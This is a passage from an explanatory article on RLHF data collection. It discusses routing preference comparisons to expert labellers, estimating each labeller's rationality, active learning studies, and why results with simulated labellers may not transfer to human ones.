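| Most expert labeller for the pair | Pairs of similar recordings | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert labeller for the pair | A mixture of both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Sending each pair to the most expert labeller more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain in balancing could be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was over 330 points. The researchers tried pairs of similar recordings because a pair that spans two regions has no expert. Similarly, Ana and Ben may both be poor at comparing a programming answer with a medical one.

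These results show the best an organiser could achieve, because the program was given each labeller's true skill on every pair. In practice the organiser has to estimate that skill, which is much harder. A labeller who has made 20 comparisons across five subjects has made an average of only four per subject, which is too few for a useful score. Scoring labellers separately by subject makes sense only for those who have made many comparisons, or when the organiser has other information, such as that a labeller has a medical degree.

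*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also lets skill vary with the subject, and chooses questions and labellers together. It looks for the set of assignments that most reduces overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. It reports better results with this method than with choosing only the questions, only the labellers, or neither.

Differences in taste cause a more serious problem here than in weighting, because a labeller whom the program stops asking has no further influence and can't improve their score, while one whose votes count for less still gets to vote. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of rationality could lead a program to ask some groups too rarely, and suggest limiting how unevenly it distributes questions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a strategy for balancing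 perspectives. It also points out that language models can now be chosen as labellers, so a program may have to decide whether to ask a person at all.

### Evidence from people

Little of this research has used human answers. The experiments on ATS, the restaurant guide and subject-specific skill all used simulated labellers. Ghosal and colleagues tested only seven people, and their program chose between kinds of feedback instead of between labellers. Each person guided a simulated robot through a grid, either by comparing two routes or by steering it with deliberately slippery controls. The program learned their goals better when it first estimated how rational they were at each task than when it assumed a β of 1 for both.

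Their simulations suggest that overestimating a labeller's rationality, β, does more harm than underestimating it. A labeller with a β of 1 gets 27% of pairs wrong when the gap between the items is 1. If the program sets β to 5 instead, the predicted error rate on those pairs is only 0.7%, so an ordinary slip counts as strong evidence that the worse item is better.

Choosing labellers by their scores makes overestimates more likely. If 624 people all have an accuracy of 0.8 and each answers 20 test questions, about seven of them will get every question right by luck. A program that always picks the top scorers will pick those seven and overestimate their accuracy. Starting everyone at a cautious estimate and continuing to test the labellers it picks would reduce this error.

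*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several methods for choosing which pairs of recorded behaviour to ask about. With simulated labellers who never erred, its own method matched or beat the others on most tasks. With crowd-sourced labels, choosing pairs worked no better than picking them at random, whichever method was used. The methods treated all the labels as coming from one person, so the results don't show whether choosing labellers would have helped. But they suggest that gains in simulations may not carry over to people. One possible reason is that a labeller who never errs settles a close pair with a single answer, whereas a person with a β of 1 gets a pair with a gap of 0.2 right only 55% of the time.
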